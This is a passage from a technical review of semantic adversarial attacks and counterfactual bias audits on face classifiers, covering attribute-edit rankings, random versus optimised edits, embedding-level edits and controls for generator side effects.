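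A rough calculation shows how much size alone could matter. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the edited and the original face in feature i, and $g_i$ the gradient of the loss with respect to that feature. Starting from the original face, the best mixture of the two lowers the loss by roughly

$$\sum_i\max(0,\,-g_i d_i).$$

Suppose every difference is 0.1, every gradient has size 0.001, and half the features have the sign that helps the attacker. An eyebrow edit that changes 2,000 features can lower the loss by 0.1, and a skin edit that changes 20,000 can lower it by 1.0. The skin edit is ten times as strong because it changes ten times as many features, even though the network is equally sensitive to each one.

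A test on a different task favours the explanation based on size. Qiu and colleagues also attacked a landmark detector, which marks the positions of the eyes, mouth and other parts of a face. They tried to make it place the eye landmarks as if the eyes had been rotated by 90 degrees. The table shows the remaining distance between the detector's output and those false positions, relative to face size, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

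| Edit | Remaining distance |
|---|---|
| None | 28.0% |
| Arched eyebrows | 23.4% |
| Smiling | 19.2% |
| Young | 17.3% |
| Fringe | 16.0% |
| Rosy cheeks | 13.2% |
| Pale skin | 10.7% |
| Eyeglasses | 8.6% |

Eyebrows are again among the weakest edits, and pale skin and eyeglasses among the strongest. A landmark detector has to respond to local shape to locate landmarks, so the eyebrow edits are probably not weak because the model learned to tolerate shape changes. The edits themselves probably explain some of the ranking.

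The area an edit covers doesn't fully explain the results either. Rosy cheeks work better than "young", which can alter the whole face. Glasses cover only a small part of the face but change those pixels a great deal, so the total change $\sum_i|d_i|$ may still be large. Dividing the reduction in loss by this total would give the network's average sensitivity per unit of change. If colour edits still scored higher than shape edits on this measure, Qiu and colleagues' interpretation would have much better support.

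In either case, the ranking is weak evidence of which attributes the verification networks confuse with identity. The edits almost never worked without the search over mixing weights, so a high rank for pale skin mainly means that the search works well with pale-skin edits.

### Random edits and optimised edits

The attacks by Joshi and colleagues adjust only attribute values, which makes the classifier failures they cause easier to interpret. The researchers' baseline of random edits also helps show whether a classifier fails on ordinary variation or only on carefully chosen faces.

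If a classifier has accuracy A after the worst of ten random edits, the average chance p̄ that a single random edit fools it must satisfy

$$1-A^{1/10}\le\bar p\le 1-A.$$

The lower limit holds if all faces are equally vulnerable, and the upper limit holds if some faces fail on every edit and the rest fail on none. The last column applies these limits to the gender classifier's results.

| Generator and attributes | Accuracy, worst of ten random edits | Accuracy, optimised edit | Chance that one random edit fools the classifier |
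|---|---|---|---|
| Fader Network, eyeglasses | 89% | 52% | 1.2% to 11% |
| Fader Network, age | 96% | 35% | 0.4% to 4% |
| Fader Network, nose shape | 90% | 14% | 1.0% to 10% |
| AttGAN, five attributes | 32.8% | 70.4% | 10.5% to 67% |
| AttGAN, six attributes | 40.4% | 39.4% | 8.7% to 60% |

With the Fader Networks, the classifier tolerated most random edits but failed on many optimised ones. Joshi and colleagues found the same pattern for their age classifier, whose accuracy on single-slider edits was 87% to 93% when the edits were random and 48% to 70% when they were optimised. Testing a model on a varied set of faces can therefore miss most of the failures an attacker would find.

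The optimised attack on the nose slider fooled the classifier on up to 86% of faces, while random draws fooled it on only 10%. That gap is surprisingly wide for a search over one number. If a fifth of the slider's range fooled the classifier on some face, ten random draws would hit that part at least once 89% of the time. So for most faces, either the values that cause an error must occupy a narrow part of the range, or the random draws must have come from a narrower range than the search could reach. In the second case, the classifier might be reliable on ordinary noses and wrong only on exaggerated ones.

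With AttGAN, by contrast, at least one random edit in ten fooled the classifier on average, so finding these errors takes no careful search. If the edited faces look real and still show the original gender, the errors are closer to the ordinary generalisation errors that Stutz and colleagues described. Running only the optimised attack would have made the classifier seem more than twice as accurate under these edits as it was.

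An error on one face may still be a quirk of that photograph. One possible check is to reuse the edit on other photographs. Song and colleagues did this with ASA, the attack that gives an image editor written instructions. In a test set of 21,500 images, instructions that had fooled an ImageNet classifier often worked again on other photographs of the same class. An edit that fools a model on many faces is better evidence about the model than one that works on a single face.

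### From attacks to bias audits

An audit for bias uses the same kind of edit without the search. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, audited a classifier that decides whether a face is smiling. They trained a GAN on faces and an encoder that recovers a photograph's latent code. For each attribute, such as facial hair, they trained a linear classifier to separate the codes of photographs with and without it, and took the direction perpendicular to its boundary. Adding this direction d to a code z gives a similar face with more facial hair. The sensitivity of the smile classifier f is the average change in its score:

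$$S=\mathbb{E}_z\big[f(G(z+d))-f(G(z))\big]$$

A beard shouldn't affect whether someone is smiling, so a value of S far from zero suggests a bias. Denton and colleagues found several attributes that affected the smile predictions.

The average can also hide an effect. If a beard raises the smile score by 0.2 on half the faces and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half, S is zero even though the beard changes the score on every face. An attack would find the faces on which the beard changes the score most, but wouldn't show whether the effect is systematic. Reporting the spread of the changes along with their average would show both systematic effects and effects that vary from face to face.

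*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) uses StyleGAN2 to generate grids of faces that vary several attributes at once, for example five hair lengths by five skin tones, so that an auditor can see whether a classifier fails on a particular combination. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) reports that a CelebA classifier for attractiveness was biased with respect to pale skin but not wearing a necklace.

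The usual alternative is to compare error rates between groups in real photographs. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) warns that this can confuse a bias in the photographs with a bias in the model. If one group's photographs were darker or blurrier, for instance, even a fair model would make more errors on them. The paper uses synthetic faces and human evaluation instead.

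### Attributes inside a recognition model

A verification network's embeddings contain information about gender and glasses, even though the network is trained to distinguish identities and has no output for either attribute. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) found in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* that the embeddings of people who share an attribute such as gender or race lie close together.

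In *SCOUT*, Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026) edited such attributes directly in the embedding, without having to redraw the face. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each 512-number embedding as a combination of a few of 8,192 learned directions. To find a direction for "bald", they looked for one that was active much more often in photographs of bald people than in those of people with thick hair. They then added that direction to an embedding and used a decoder to turn the result into a picture.

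Comparing SCOUT with StyleCLIP, which edits the picture, gives a rough idea of how much an image generator changes besides the attribute. When both methods made glasses equally apparent, the edited embedding's similarity to the original was 0.90 with SCOUT and 0.71 with StyleCLIP. StyleCLIP may have shifted the embedding further because it made unintended changes to the face. But real glasses might also shift the embedding further than SCOUT does, for instance by hiding part of the eyes.

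Todorov and colleagues also moved embeddings far along each of the 8,192 directions in turn. Before these changes, the four networks rejected 0.20% to 0.33% of same-person pairs at a threshold that accepted 1% of different-person pairs. The most disruptive direction raised the rejection rate to only 0.73%. Changing a single concept in the embedding is therefore a poor way to dodge recognition, so a successful dodging attack probably changes much more than the attribute it is named after.

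### One edit can move several attributes

Generators tend to change correlated attributes together, which is as much a problem for audits as for attacks. In CelebA, smiling is strongly correlated with several other attributes. If young people in the photographs also wear more make-up, a generator may add make-up whenever it makes a face younger. For small edits, the measured sensitivity to attribute a is roughly

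$$S_a\approx w_a\Delta_a+\sum_{j\ne a}w_j\Delta_j,$$

where $\Delta_j$ is how much the edit changes attribute j and $w_j$ is the classifier's true sensitivity to it. Suppose a smile classifier ignores age but raises its score by 0.3 for heavy make-up, and the "young" edit adds half of that make-up. The audit reports a sensitivity to age of 0.15, although the true value is zero. A side effect with the opposite sign could hide a real bias in the same way.

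Denton and colleagues reduced the problem by balancing their data. When they fitted the direction for each attribute, they made smiling and CelebA's "male" label equally common among photographs with and without that attribute. This helps keep smiles and gender out of the "young" direction but doesn't remove make-up from it. They decided not to edit the "male" attribute, partly because the edit would change many features at once that people read as signs of gender.

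The audit with face grids makes the directions orthogonal, meaning at right angles to one another. If v is the direction for hair length and u is the direction for skin tone, with length 1, the corrected hair direction is

$$v'=v-(v\cdot u)\,u.$$

With v = (0.8, 0.6) and u = (1, 0), this gives v′ = (0, 0.6). Moving along v′ no longer changes a linear estimate of skin tone, but StyleGAN2 isn't linear, so the skin in the picture may still change.

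Whether an edit to one facial attribute should also change others depends on what is being tested. A test of how a classifier would treat the same person at 70 may reasonably include grey hair, but a test of its response to wrinkles alone should leave the hair unchanged. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* uses a causal model that specifies how the attributes affect one another. Its results depend on whether that model is right, but the model lets readers see what the audit tests.

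### Separating reliance on glasses from a generator's side effects

Suppose a gender classifier changes its answer on 12% of women's faces when a generator adds glasses to them. Several controls would help show whether the glasses caused the changes.

| Control | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Redraw the faces without editing them | Errors that come from the generator's copying |
| Make a random latent change that alters the picture equally | Whether any change of that size has the same effect |
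| Ask people to rate age, make-up and other attributes before and after | Which other properties the edit moved |
| Repeat the edit with a generator trained on different photographs | Effects of CelebA's particular correlations |
| Photograph the same women with and without glasses | Whether the effect occurs without any generator |

If redrawing and random changes each affect only 1% of the answers, but people also see more masculine eyebrows in the edited faces, the eyebrows may be the cause. The researcher could then restore the original eyebrows and retest the classifier. Todorov and colleagues used a version of the second-generator control, decoding the same edited embeddings with two independently trained decoders. The intended attribute became more visible with both, though by different amounts.

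Real photographs are the most direct check, but they are slow to collect and work only for properties that a person can easily change. For nose shape or apparent age, researchers could test the audit on classifiers whose weaknesses they already know. For example, they could train one gender classifier on photographs in which most of the men wear glasses, and another on photographs in which glasses are equally common among women and men. A sound audit should show a much larger effect of glasses in the first classifier. If it shows the same large effect in both, the generator's other changes to the image are a more likely cause than the glasses.
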